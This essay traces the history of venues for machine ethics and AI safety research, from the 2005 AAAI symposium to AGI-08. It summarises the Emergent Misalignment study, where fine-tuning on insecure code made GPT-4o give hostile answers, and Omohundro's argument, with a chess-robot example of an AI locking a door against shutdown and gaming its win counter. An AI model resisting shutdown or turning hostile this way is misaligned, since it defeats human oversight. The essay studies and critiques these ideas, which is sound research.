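# Scientific Venues for AI Safety and Ethics, and How They Shaped the Research

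## How research venues work, and where machine ethics was published before 2005

Since 2005, researchers who study the moral behaviour and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have founded workshops, conferences and journals for their work. A venue here means any meeting or periodical where researchers present or publish. Some of the founders were philosophers and others were computer scientists. Over the same two decades, much of the research moved from philosophical discussion towards experiments, proofs and software. Did the new venues help cause that change, or was it already under way?

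It is hard to tell whether a venue changed the research or only collected it. People usually share an interest before anyone organises a meeting about it, so a rise in technical papers after a venue's founding is consistent with both. Better evidence would be what the organisers asked for, what the reviewers rejected, and whether the contributors had already been publishing the same kind of work elsewhere. If they had, the venue mostly gave existing research a new place to appear, but if they changed their methods to get accepted, the venue also influenced how the research was done.

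### From preprint to journal

In most disciplines, researchers send their papers to a journal. Computer scientists typically start by posting a preprint, a draft that anyone can read and no one has reviewed. They may also take an early version to a workshop, a small meeting that usually runs alongside a larger conference. They then submit the paper to a conference, and sometimes to a journal after that. Conferences and journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge the manuscript and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An accepted paper normally becomes an archival publication, a permanent, citable version of record that the author usually cannot publish again elsewhere.

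One recent AI safety paper went through all of these stages. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class.

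The preprint is dated 24 February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was quoting it on his blog by the next day. A preprint lets researchers publish quickly and put a date on their claim to a finding, but it has not been peer reviewed.

Betley and colleagues also took the paper to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Workshop organisers review lightly. At the AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR 2026, for example, they check one class of submission only for eligibility and relevance, and no accepted submission becomes archival. Authors get an audience and comments while they can still change the work, and they remain free to submit it elsewhere. People also bring unfinished results to small meetings. In a talk that the safety research organisation FAR.AI posted as *Emergent Misalignment*, a co-author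 showed new experiments that were still "unpublished and hot off the press".

Betley and colleagues then presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), as both a poster and a talk, on 15 July 2025. The version of record is on pages 4043 to 4068 of volume 267 of the proceedings series. On a computer scientist's CV, this is the entry that a hiring committee looks for.

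Journal review overlapped with the conference. *Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April 2025, three months before the ICML talk, accepted it on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint. In the *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) treat the conference paper as previous work and add to it. They follow how the behaviour develops during training, find it in base models (models without the later training that teaches them to follow instructions), and report a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

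*Nature* also published the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*. One referee found the result surprising and important, asked for a clearer account of how it related to known problems, and recommended acceptance in the second round. Another, writing with a co-reviewer, called the observations original "but of questionable significance". This referee asked for tests in subjects other than code, an explanation of the mechanism, defences against the effect, and a different name for it, because "emergent" already has a meaning in the study of complex systems. The same referee still had substantial reservations about the revision, but the editors accepted the paper. The title of the *Nature* version does not include the word "emergent", though the text keeps the term and defends it.

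The referees also disagreed about the follow-up work. The favourable one counted the amount of it as a sign of the paper's significance, but the critical one gave it little weight because it had not passed peer review.

Seven months of review changed the research itself less than one might expect. The manuscript that the referees first saw already included the experiments on base models and on the course of training. The referees' main demand was for evidence from other subjects, and here the published article relies heavily on work that other groups had done in the meantime with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar material. Judging by the referee reports, review did more for how the authors explained their result and related it to earlier ideas. By the time the journal certified the finding, other researchers had been building on it for months. A single famous paper is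 weak evidence about venues in general.

### Conferences for computer scientists, journals for philosophers

In a 2009 editorial, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), described how conferences became the main place to publish computer science. They had been dominant since the early 1980s, but promotion committees kept asking for journal papers. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, issued a memo on tenure that endorsed conferences as the primary means of publication, partly because they were faster. A conference paper took about seven months to reach print, compared with one or two years for a journal paper.

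Vardi thought that relying on conferences might be a mistake. He wrote that programme committees review under severe time pressure, and that the careful journal refereeing meant to follow usually doesn't happen because authors seldom write the journal version. He also did not accept speed as a reason to prefer conferences, since physicists share results quickly by posting preprints and the journal *Science* typically reached a decision within two months.

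Young researchers have received conflicting advice about where to publish. Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a department chair who wanted assistant professors to skip conferences and stay in their offices writing journal papers. He has also met new PhDs whose advisers told them not to bother with journals. He calls both pieces of advice truly awful.

Philosophers face no such choice, because outside computer science a conference paper earns almost no credit and the journal article certifies the work. There are decent reasons for this besides habit. In *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, a 2011 opinion piece in Vardi's magazine, Joseph Halpern and David Parkes point out that journals have looser page limits and no deadlines, so authors can set out an argument at length and revise it through several rounds. They add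 that conference reviewers rarely check a proof as thoroughly as journal reviewers do. An extended philosophical argument requires much the same space and careful review as a long proof.

Philosophers and computer scientists who write together have trouble choosing where to publish, and any field that needs both has this problem from the start. If a joint paper on moral reasoning in machines appears in conference proceedings, the computer scientist gets full credit and the philosopher gets almost none. The philosopher may also be unable to publish it again where it would count, since journals outside computing are, as Halpern and Parkes put it, "very reluctant to take papers where versions have appeared previously". Their example is from biology, where some leading journals would not publish work that had already appeared at the main computational biology conferences. If the paper goes to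 a philosophy journal instead, the computer scientist waits longer for a publication that fewer close colleagues will read.

Organisers have found a partial way round this problem. By 2011 the ACM's conference on electronic commerce, which draws economists as well as computer scientists, let authors submit a full paper for review and print only a one-page abstract. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, offers the same option in its 2026 call, which the research programme AlgoSoc reproduces. The programme chairs of FAccT (2025), the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, wrote that they knew from experience "how difficult it can be to place interdisciplinary research" in leading venues. Authors at FAccT may present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, which leaves it free for a law review or a journal in their own discipline. Most have still chosen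 to publish in the proceedings. That could mean the problem is smaller than it sounds, or that the people most affected by it do not submit.

The number of submissions is also straining the old division of labour. IJCAI-ECAI, a large general AI conference, charges 100 dollars per submission for its 2026 meeting, according to its *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)*, but waives the fee if none of the authors has another paper under review there. The organisers present the fee as part of an effort to revitalise peer review. From 2027, researchers who want to present a paper at CSCW, an ACM conference on cooperative work with computers, must first have one accepted by either of two journals. Authors may also have to pay for a permanent record. At ACM DIS, a design conference, those whose institutions have no agreement with the ACM pay 250 or 350 dollars per paper in 2026, after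 a 65% discount, unless they obtain a waiver, according to the conference's notice *ACMs New Open Access Publishing Model*.

### Four names for overlapping work

Founders of venues have called their subject machine ethics, AI ethics, AI safety or alignment, and the name affects who submits papers and who reviews them. A hypothetical hospital program that decides which patient gets the next free bed in intensive care illustrates how these subjects differ.

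Machine ethics is research on building machines that consider ethics when they act. A researcher in this field would ask how a program could weigh one patient's claim against the greater benefit to another, and whether it could give a moral reason for its choice. The older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with computers.

AI ethics covers the moral and social effects of AI systems, such as unfair treatment and lack of accountability. Here the researcher would check whether the program ranks some groups of patients lower because doctors gave them less care in the past, and would ask who is accountable to a family when the program makes a wrong decision.

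Researchers in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, including harm from systems more capable than today's. They would worry about how the hospital's program would handle an epidemic unlike anything in its training data. They might also ask whether the staff could still overrule a much more capable successor that ran the entire hospital.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Suppose a hospital uses a program to assign intensive care beds and scores it on the death rate in the unit. The program could score very well by refusing beds to the sickest patients, which would meet the goal the hospital wrote down but not the one it intended.

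These questions overlap. Turning away the sickest patients is also unjust, and a program that could reason about moral duty might not do it. But the methods differ a good deal, so a reviewer who can judge a statistical test for unequal treatment may have no opinion on a formal model of moral duty.

### The scattered literature before 2005

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back to Waldrop (1987), *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, publishes for its members. The article begins with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who in 1940 grew tired of stories about robots that destroy their makers. He imagined robots as engineered products with three built-in safeguards, in order of priority: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself. Waldrop, a science journalist, argued that intelligent machines will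 embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that the world perhaps needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The article reached AI researchers but did not by itself establish a research programme.

Two journals covered subjects related to machine ethics. *AI & Society*, started in 1987, dealt with the social consequences of AI, and *Ethics and Information Technology*, started in 1999, published moral philosophy about computing. A philosopher could discuss a computer's responsibility in such a journal, but a programmer with a working prototype of a moral reasoner would probably have had a harder time finding reviewers who could judge the code.

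The best-known early research paper, "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", appeared in neither. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published it in 2000 in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that can take moral considerations into account in its decisions. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalls that an AI journal had invited him to write something, and that he found his topic on a list of problems where a leading AI researcher thought philosophers could help. Allen was a philosopher of mind and of science who had worked mostly on animal cognition. He was, by his own account, "not an ethicist", so he talked to his colleague Varner, who was one, and Varner joined him.

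The two of them began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute what an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's tells it to do. Bentham's utilitarianism asks for the action with the best total consequences. Computers can do the adding, but consequences go on without end. As Allen says in the interview, there is not enough time in the world to compute them all, even with perfect information. A machine that has to act in time therefore needs ready dispositions to behave acceptably, as people do, and principles to check them against. This engineering point was in print five years before machine ethics had a symposium, which is evidence against crediting the later venues with making the subject technical.

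Other work fit existing venues even less well. Hall published *Ethics for Machines* (2000) as an essay on his own website. In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime argued that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI come from people mistakenly identifying with machines. They felt obliged to defend the topic before discussing it, and conceded that some readers would see ethics and psychology as an "insubstantial domain" compared with a technical problem.

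An author in this position could publish, though Allen needed an invitation, someone else's list and a nearby colleague. There was no regular call for papers from which others could learn that the topic existed, and no pool of reviewers who knew both ethics and programming. There was also no settled vocabulary, and nobody could assume that the next author had read the last one.

The subject may have needed more than a venue. Several years after the first dedicated symposium, Allen said in an interview that he still saw relatively little work on giving machines ethical sensitivity. He attributed this to the newness of the field and to temperament. He said that engineers like well-defined problems while philosophers like controversial ones, and that it is "quite a challenge to bring the two cultures together".

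## The 2005 AAAI symposium on machine ethics

### From a workshop paper to a symposium

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, of the University of Connecticut, and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, of the University of Hartford, had the idea of a research programme on machine ethics around the turn of the century. In 2004, they and the computer scientist Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop alongside the AAAI conference in San Jose. The workshop was about agent organizations, or how to get many independent programs to work together. It was an odd place for a paper on ethics, but there was no obviously better one.

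In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalls that most people in those years thought of machine ethics as science fiction and expected it to stay that way. He thinks they had too narrow an idea of which behaviour raises ethical questions and underestimated how soon autonomous systems would arrive. The team responded by keeping its claims modest. It set out to show that a system can do ethically significant things well before it is fully autonomous, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what such a system does. It deliberately stuck to immediate, practical problems, hoping to win over some of the sceptics.

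This is one founder's memory after seventeen years, and he names no sceptics. The disbelief can't have been universal, since AAAI gave the team a symposium a year later and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, helped pay for the work.

AAAI held the symposium in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005, as one of eight that weekend. The Andersons and Armen cochaired it. The organisers wanted people from many disciplines to agree on goals for machine ethics and on the research needed to reach them.

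Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, mentions earlier workshops that he co-chaired over three summers in Baden, Germany, where machine morality was a fairly minor topic. By his account, the Arlington meeting was the first on machine ethics backed by "the AI establishment in America".

### Nineteen papers

AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers and a preface in the symposium's technical report. The table classifies them by title and, where a title is unclear, by how researchers later described the work.

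| Type of paper | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical or legal | 11 | Asimov's laws as a basis for machine ethics; the ethical status of autonomous robots; the legal status of a nonbiological machine |
| Design proposal | 5 | A household robot guided by utilitarianism; a test for rules based on Kant; a safety check based on opinions found on the web |
| Working program | 3 | Jeremy and W.D.; a neural network that classifies moral cases; two programs that compare or retrieve cases |

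Several philosophers asked what a machine would have to be before ethics applied to it. Steve Torrance argued that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that a full ethical agent must therefore be organic. In her paper, Susan Anderson objected to Asimov's three laws, mainly because they rank duties in a fixed order. She thought that any duty could give way to a stronger one in some situation.

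The design proposals had little in common. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted a household robot to search the web for what people say about an action, count the approving and disapproving words nearby, and follow the majority. Tom Powers considered how a computer could apply Kant's test, which accepts a personal rule only if everyone could follow it. The computer would generalise the rule and then check it for contradictions with the rules it had already accepted. The plan for a utilitarian robot, the Utilibot, started from the consumer market, where companies had sold 1.2 million domestic service robots by 2003. The plan came from a different team than the Andersons and Armen, and it cites their workshop paper from the year before.

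Marcello Guarini had trained a small neural network on cases of killing and of letting someone die, each with a motive and a consequence, and it gave plausible verdicts on new cases. Bruce McLaren presented two older programs, neither of which recommends an action. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO searches a database of engineering cases for those that resemble a new one.

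Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello wanted to prove mathematically that a robot would take only permissible actions. They had written software that carried out proofs in a logic of obligation, but they had no robot for it to control, so their paper is hard to classify as either a program or a design proposal. The table lists it as a design proposal. If it were listed as a program, there would be four programs and four design proposals.

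Wallach, who gave a paper there, described a similar breakdown. He told an audience about a year later that most of the topics were philosophical or legal, or concerned how a theory might become computational. Only three presentations had anything to do with implementations, he said, and those were "pretty primitive".

Technical work was therefore a minority at the symposium, but it had begun earlier. McLaren had published on SIROCCO by 2003, and the Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy under the 2004 workshop.

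### Jeremy

Jeremy takes its name from Jeremy Bentham. It applies his theory in the form that philosophers call hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone affected counting equally. The full calculation for one action is

total net pleasure = sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

with displeasure as a negative intensity. The program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe is simpler, because the user does not enter a duration. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, and chooses one of five levels, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2). Then the user chooses how likely the effect is: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, does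 the same for everyone else on the list, and adds up the results. After repeating this for each possible action, it displays the one with the highest total, or more than one if there is a tie.

Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, share a hospital room, and a nurse has to decide whether Ann's visitors may stay late while Bob is trying to sleep. If they stay, Ann will very likely be very pleased (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and Bob is somewhat likely to be somewhat annoyed (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), for a total of 1.1. If they leave, Ann will very likely be somewhat disappointed (−0.8) and Bob is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased (0.5), for a total of −0.3. Jeremy would recommend letting the visitors stay.

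Duration can change the answer. Suppose Ann's pleasure or disappointment lasts one hour, but Bob stays tired or rested for four. Then letting the visitors stay scores 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and sending them home scores −0.8 + 2 = 1.2.

Anderson and colleagues saw advantages in leaving the arithmetic to a machine, because people tend to estimate where they should calculate, and they favour themselves and their friends. They conclude that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person can, given the same data. That condition is important because a human user has to supply Jeremy's data, deciding whom to list and how each of them will feel. Without those decisions, the program would face the problem Colin Allen raised, that consequences go on without end.

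The theory also gives answers that most people reject. The article uses the standard example of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. On Jeremy's scales, the victim contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 and each of the five contributes 1.6, so killing scores 6.4. Not killing reverses the signs and scores −6.4, so the program recommends killing.

Jeremy's short scale makes this worse. Its lowest entry is "very displeasurable", so a death counts no more than a very unpleasant afternoon. Killing one person to give five others a very pleasant evening would also score 6.4, while leaving everyone alone would score at most 1.6, from the person who stays alive. Bentham could reply that death deprives someone of decades of pleasure, but Jeremy can't count that loss because it has no entry for duration.

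The user also cannot enter what anyone deserves. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, give this as a reason for moving on from utilitarianism. Utilitarianism considers only future consequences, so it ignores people's rights and what they have earned by their past behaviour. Few ethicists today are satisfied with it.

### W.D. and the trouble with weights

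W.D., the other program in the team's symposium paper, is named after the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, any of which a stronger one can override. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He gave no procedure for cases where these duties conflict and told people to use their intuition, which, as Anderson and colleagues point out, lets them rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

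The program W.D. gives each duty a weight. For each action, it multiplies the degree to which the action satisfies or violates each duty by that duty's weight and adds up the products. It then recommends the action with the highest total. If the user disagrees, the program adjusts the weights.

In a made-up example, you have promised to have dinner with a friend, and a soup kitchen asks you to help that evening. Going to the dinner scores +1 for keeping promises and −1 for doing good. Going to the soup kitchen scores −1 and +2. If both duties have a weight of 1, dinner gets 0 and the soup kitchen gets 1, so the program sends you to the soup kitchen. You object that you should keep your promise. Suppose the program then doubles the weight on promises. Dinner now gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the soup kitchen gets −2 + 2 = 0, so the program sends you to dinner.

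But on your way to the restaurant you find an injured stranger. Walking on scores +1 for the promise and −2 for doing good, while stopping to help scores −1 and +2. With the new weights both options total 0, so the program can't choose between them. When you object again, the weight on promises drops to 1.75, which gives the right answer both here and in the earlier case. Enough objections from a sensible user could give W.D. sensible weights, but training by a selfish user would presumably make its advice selfish.

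The team soon gave up on weights. Its next program, MedEthEx, learned from cases on which ethicists agree. It advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involves three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence). Anderson and colleagues write that a weighted sum of the duties can't express how they relate. Their own scales support this. The table below leaves out beneficence.

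| Patient | Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision not fully autonomous, some preventable harm | Try again | −1 | +1 |
| | Accept | +1 | −1 |
| Decision fully autonomous, severe preventable harm | Try again | −1 | +2 |
| | Accept | +2 | −2 |

The health worker should try again with the patient whose decision is not fully autonomous, perhaps because of pain or an irrational fear. The health worker should accept the decision of the other patient, who is refusing an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. If *a* is the weight of autonomy and *n* is the weight of nonmaleficence, trying again scores higher for the first patient only if *n* − *a* is greater than *a* − *n*, so *n* must be greater than *a*. Accepting scores higher for the second patient only if 2*a* − 2*n* is greater than 2*n* − *a*, so *n* must be less than three quarters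 of *a*. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions, so no number of objections from a user could produce weights that fit both cases.

MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It needed four training cases out of a possible 18. (Wallach remembered 16, and called the program's world "a very confined ethical universe".) As Susan Anderson states it in the interview, the rule it found is to challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The rule therefore never challenges a fully autonomous decision, whatever the other violations, which a weighted sum can't imitate on these scales.

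The team had hoped that programming would teach ethicists something. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they predict that AI researchers will force a close look at what it takes to apply a theory to particular cases. The failure of weights is a decent example, since people ordinarily talk about "weighing duties" in such conflicts. The rule itself is less of a discovery, because ethicists had supplied the verdicts and the team had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than others do.

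### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The symposium's most lasting philosophical contribution was probably James Moor's classification of ethical robots. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, presented five categories in Arlington but dropped the one about autonomy when he published the paper in 2006. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains the remaining four.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot jockeys that reduced the use of children in camel races in Qatar.
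- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, but neither contains any ethical principle.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation, apply general principles to it, and work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict.
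- A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example.

Moor advised aiming for explicit ethical agents. He thought implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ethical agents might never exist. His advice suited programmers, who could now set aside the question of whether a machine is conscious, much as chess programmers do. The Andersons adopted the distinction and say in the interview that they try to create explicit ethical agents. Moor's philosophical distinction gave technical work a target, which is some reason not to treat the eleven philosophical papers as competitors of the other eight.

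It is less clear which programs qualify. Jeremy applies only one principle, so it never has to resolve a conflict between principles. MedEthEx resolves such conflicts, but only in a single dilemma. In 2009, Moor still called a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic. He proposed testing candidates by asking them to justify their decisions and comparing their answers with those of good human decision-makers.

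Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, and that Moor fails to refute this view. This seems right for the watch, at least. If it is right for all of them, programmers lose little, because they can build the same machine and call it something else.

### What the reviewers turned down

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a paper that would have added a different approach to the symposium. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) describes a mind as a set of reinforcement learning processes, in which a system tries out behaviour and learns to repeat what brings a reward. On this view, a machine's ethics consist of what it is rewarded for. Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for long-term human happiness, with special attention to the least happy people.

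Critics had told Hibbard that such a machine might manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognise humans and their happiness better than we do. His reply assumes that the designers have already tied the reward to real happiness, but the critics' point was that they might tie it to something that only looks like happiness. Still, he was arguing about alignment, though not by that name, in a paper for the first symposium on machine ethics.

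The reviewers rejected Hibbard's paper, but the organisers invited him to bring a poster and a short abstract. He responded on his website with a *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He complained of a poor reviewing process and said that, except for Guarini's, every paper in the technical report that discussed implementation did so in terms of logic. He thought this a serious omission, because a machine that learns from experience may override hand-written ethical rules. He also complained that the symposium hardly discussed the practical effects of intelligent machines, such as nearly complete unemployment. He knew of at least one other rejected paper that discussed them, by a well-known writer on AI ethics.

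Hibbard's description of the programme is too sweeping. Jeremy does arithmetic, W.D. adjusts numerical weights in response to a user's objections, Rzepka and Araki count words on the web, and McLaren's programs compare cases. Powers used logic in the strict sense, as did Arkoudas and his colleagues. But Hibbard was right that reinforcement learning was missing, since nothing in the list of titles points to it. With hindsight this was a large gap, because AI companies now use reinforcement learning from people's ratings to shape how their language models behave.

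The organisers' 2007 report on the symposium gives a more settled account, in which computer scientists and philosophers met to clarify a new field and discuss different approaches to an ethical machine. Six of the eight individual symposium papers in its reference list describe a program or a design, although such papers made up less than half of the programme. The report also discusses at least two philosophers, Moor and Torrance, who wrote none of the eight. Even so, the organisers seem to have been more interested in the technical papers than their share of the programme would suggest.

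A preference for near-term problems explains the rejection of Hibbard's paper better than a reluctance to accept technical work does. The paper contains a theory of mind but no program or experiment, and its central thesis is political: the public should be educated about machine intelligence and should demand regulation of such machines' goals. The organisers were trying to escape a reputation for science fiction, and a paper about machines that could take every job would not have helped them. Researchers had to present arguments about far more capable machines at other meetings. One example is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal-directed system would try to acquire resources and protect itself.

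### After the symposium

A symposium report counts for little on an academic CV, so the participants needed better places to publish. In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue on machine ethics for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for AI researchers and engineers. Participants in the Arlington symposium, including Moor, Guarini, Powers and Bringsjord, wrote much of it. The Andersons also presented MedEthEx that year at a conference on innovative applications of AI. In April 2006 Wallach and Allen ran a comparable workshop at an artificial life conference at Indiana University.

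The Andersons wrote their own report on the symposium for *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal that Moor was editing by 2009. They addressed the problem of having two audiences by writing for each separately. This is hard work, but it is easier for a team that includes both a philosopher and a computer scientist.

In 2011 Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a collection of essays edited by the Andersons. In the general introduction, six years after the symposium, they still call the subject "a new field of research". In their own chapter, they extend the method of MedEthEx so that a program learns, through a dialogue with ethicists, the ethically relevant features of a dilemma and the duties themselves, as well as the principle for deciding between those duties. People could cite the book and teach from it, but the field also needed a regular venue for new papers.

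The Andersons sent their work to many venues, as the project list on Machine Ethics shows. GenEth, their next program, appeared at AAAI and in the robotics journal *Paladyn* between 2012 and 2014, and they spoke at AAAI's workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015. Later projects went to *Artificial Intelligence*, *AI and Ethics* and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and the most recent entry on the list begins in 2022. None of these venues specializes in machine ethics. Other authors presented work on the subject at AIES, whose first meeting in 2018 included papers on how to tell implicit from explicit ethical agents and on duty-based ethics for machines.

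There is little sign of a regular conference or journal devoted to machine ethics in 2025 and 2026. The name may have gone out of use while the work continued elsewhere. Michael Anderson said in the 2021 interview that he sees little difference between machine ethics and AI ethics, except that AI ethics concentrates on problems with recent systems based on deep learning, which requires training large neural networks on a lot of data. He doubted that deep learning could do much for machine ethics, because there is very little data on ethics. If other researchers in the field shared that doubt, they had little reason to take their work to the machine learning conferences.

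## Meetings on long-term AI risk, 2008 to 2014

The 2005 symposium left little room for arguments about machines far more capable than those of the day. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers discussed such machines at a small conference in Memphis, on a panel that the president of AAAI set up, and at a conference in Oxford. The same small community attended both the Memphis and Oxford meetings. The panel's members were mainstream AI researchers, and most doubted that the danger was real.

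### The first AGI conference

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This was the original aim of AI research, but by the 2000s nearly everyone in the field was building specialised systems. The AI developer Ben Goertzel wanted to revive the old aim, and in May 2006 he helped organise a small workshop on it in Bethesda, Maryland. A year later, in *Announcement*, Goertzel (2007) invited academics and non-academics to a larger, more formal conference, which he hoped would be "an historic occasion".

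The AGI-08 conference took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, and AAAI was one of its sponsors. Its proceedings contain 32 full papers, 9 short position statements and 9 workshop papers. Most of the full papers were about how to build a general intelligence, for example by combining logic with simulation. Only one of them, Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, had "ethics" in its title.

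The organisers put most of the discussion of consequences into a workshop after the main conference. They complained that earlier futurist meetings had often ignored the technical details of AGI, and wanted the workshop to take full account of them. Bill Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethics reviewers had rejected in 2005, spoke at both the workshop and the main conference. Other workshop papers included "The Artilect War" and "Engineering Utopia", titles that were unlikely to reassure anyone who thought of the subject as science fiction.

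The conference became a yearly event but stayed small. The organisers of AGI-09 (2008) limited attendance to 150, and about 150 people came to the fifth meeting in 2012.

### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, had a ten-minute slot at the Memphis workshop. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His example in the talk, which he posted in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

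1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.
2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. Because an improvement pays off for the rest of its existence, it will try to improve itself and will work around any barrier to doing so.
3. A careless change could alter its goal. The system will therefore make the goal explicit as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
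4. It will choose the action with the highest expected utility, because otherwise it could lose resources and get nothing in return.
5. It will protect its utility function, since a robot that no longer values chess will play less of it.
6. It will protect itself, since a robot that is off plays no chess.
7. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

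Omohundro concludes that designers must build human values into such systems along with intelligence.

Omohundro supports the claim about expected utility with a result from economics. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without getting anywhere it likes better. Competition in a market or in evolution creates pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that competitors happen to exploit. Omohundro thinks a system that examines its own design would look for every inconsistency and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

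The expected utility of an action is

expected utility = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability × utility)

Suppose the chess robot assigns each game a utility of 1 and expects to play 1,000 more if it stays on. There is a 50% chance that a technician will come in and switch it off. The robot can prevent this by locking the door, which takes as long as ten games. Leaving the door open has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, and locking it has an expected utility of 1,000 − 10 = 990. The robot therefore locks the door, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

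Omohundro mentions three exceptions to the claim that systems will protect their utility functions. One is a strange utility function that rewards its own alteration. Another is a system that deletes part of its utility function to save storage. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a system that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets its rivals know, in order to deter them. He also warns that a robot whose goal is a high number in its win counter could raise the number without playing.

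In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he had expected audiences to respond to his argument by starting work on safe designs. Some people instead stood up, red in the face, and shouted that "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

### The main objection

The most serious objection is that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). For example, he could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must go further and show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

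In the chess robot example, suppose locking the door would also trap the technician inside, and the designers have given that outcome a utility of −600. Locking the door then scores 990 − 600 = 390, which is less than 500, so the robot leaves it open. If the designers had chosen −400, locking the door would have scored 590, and the robot would have locked the technician in.

Omohundro can accept all of this, because he defines drives as tendencies that designers can counteract. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals is extremely hard, though simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. The remaining dispute is over how badly designers are likely to fail. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they would fail badly enough. One reason he gives for optimism is that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence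 whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own. GPT-4o also gave hostile answers after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. But Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that a chess robot would cause a catastrophe.

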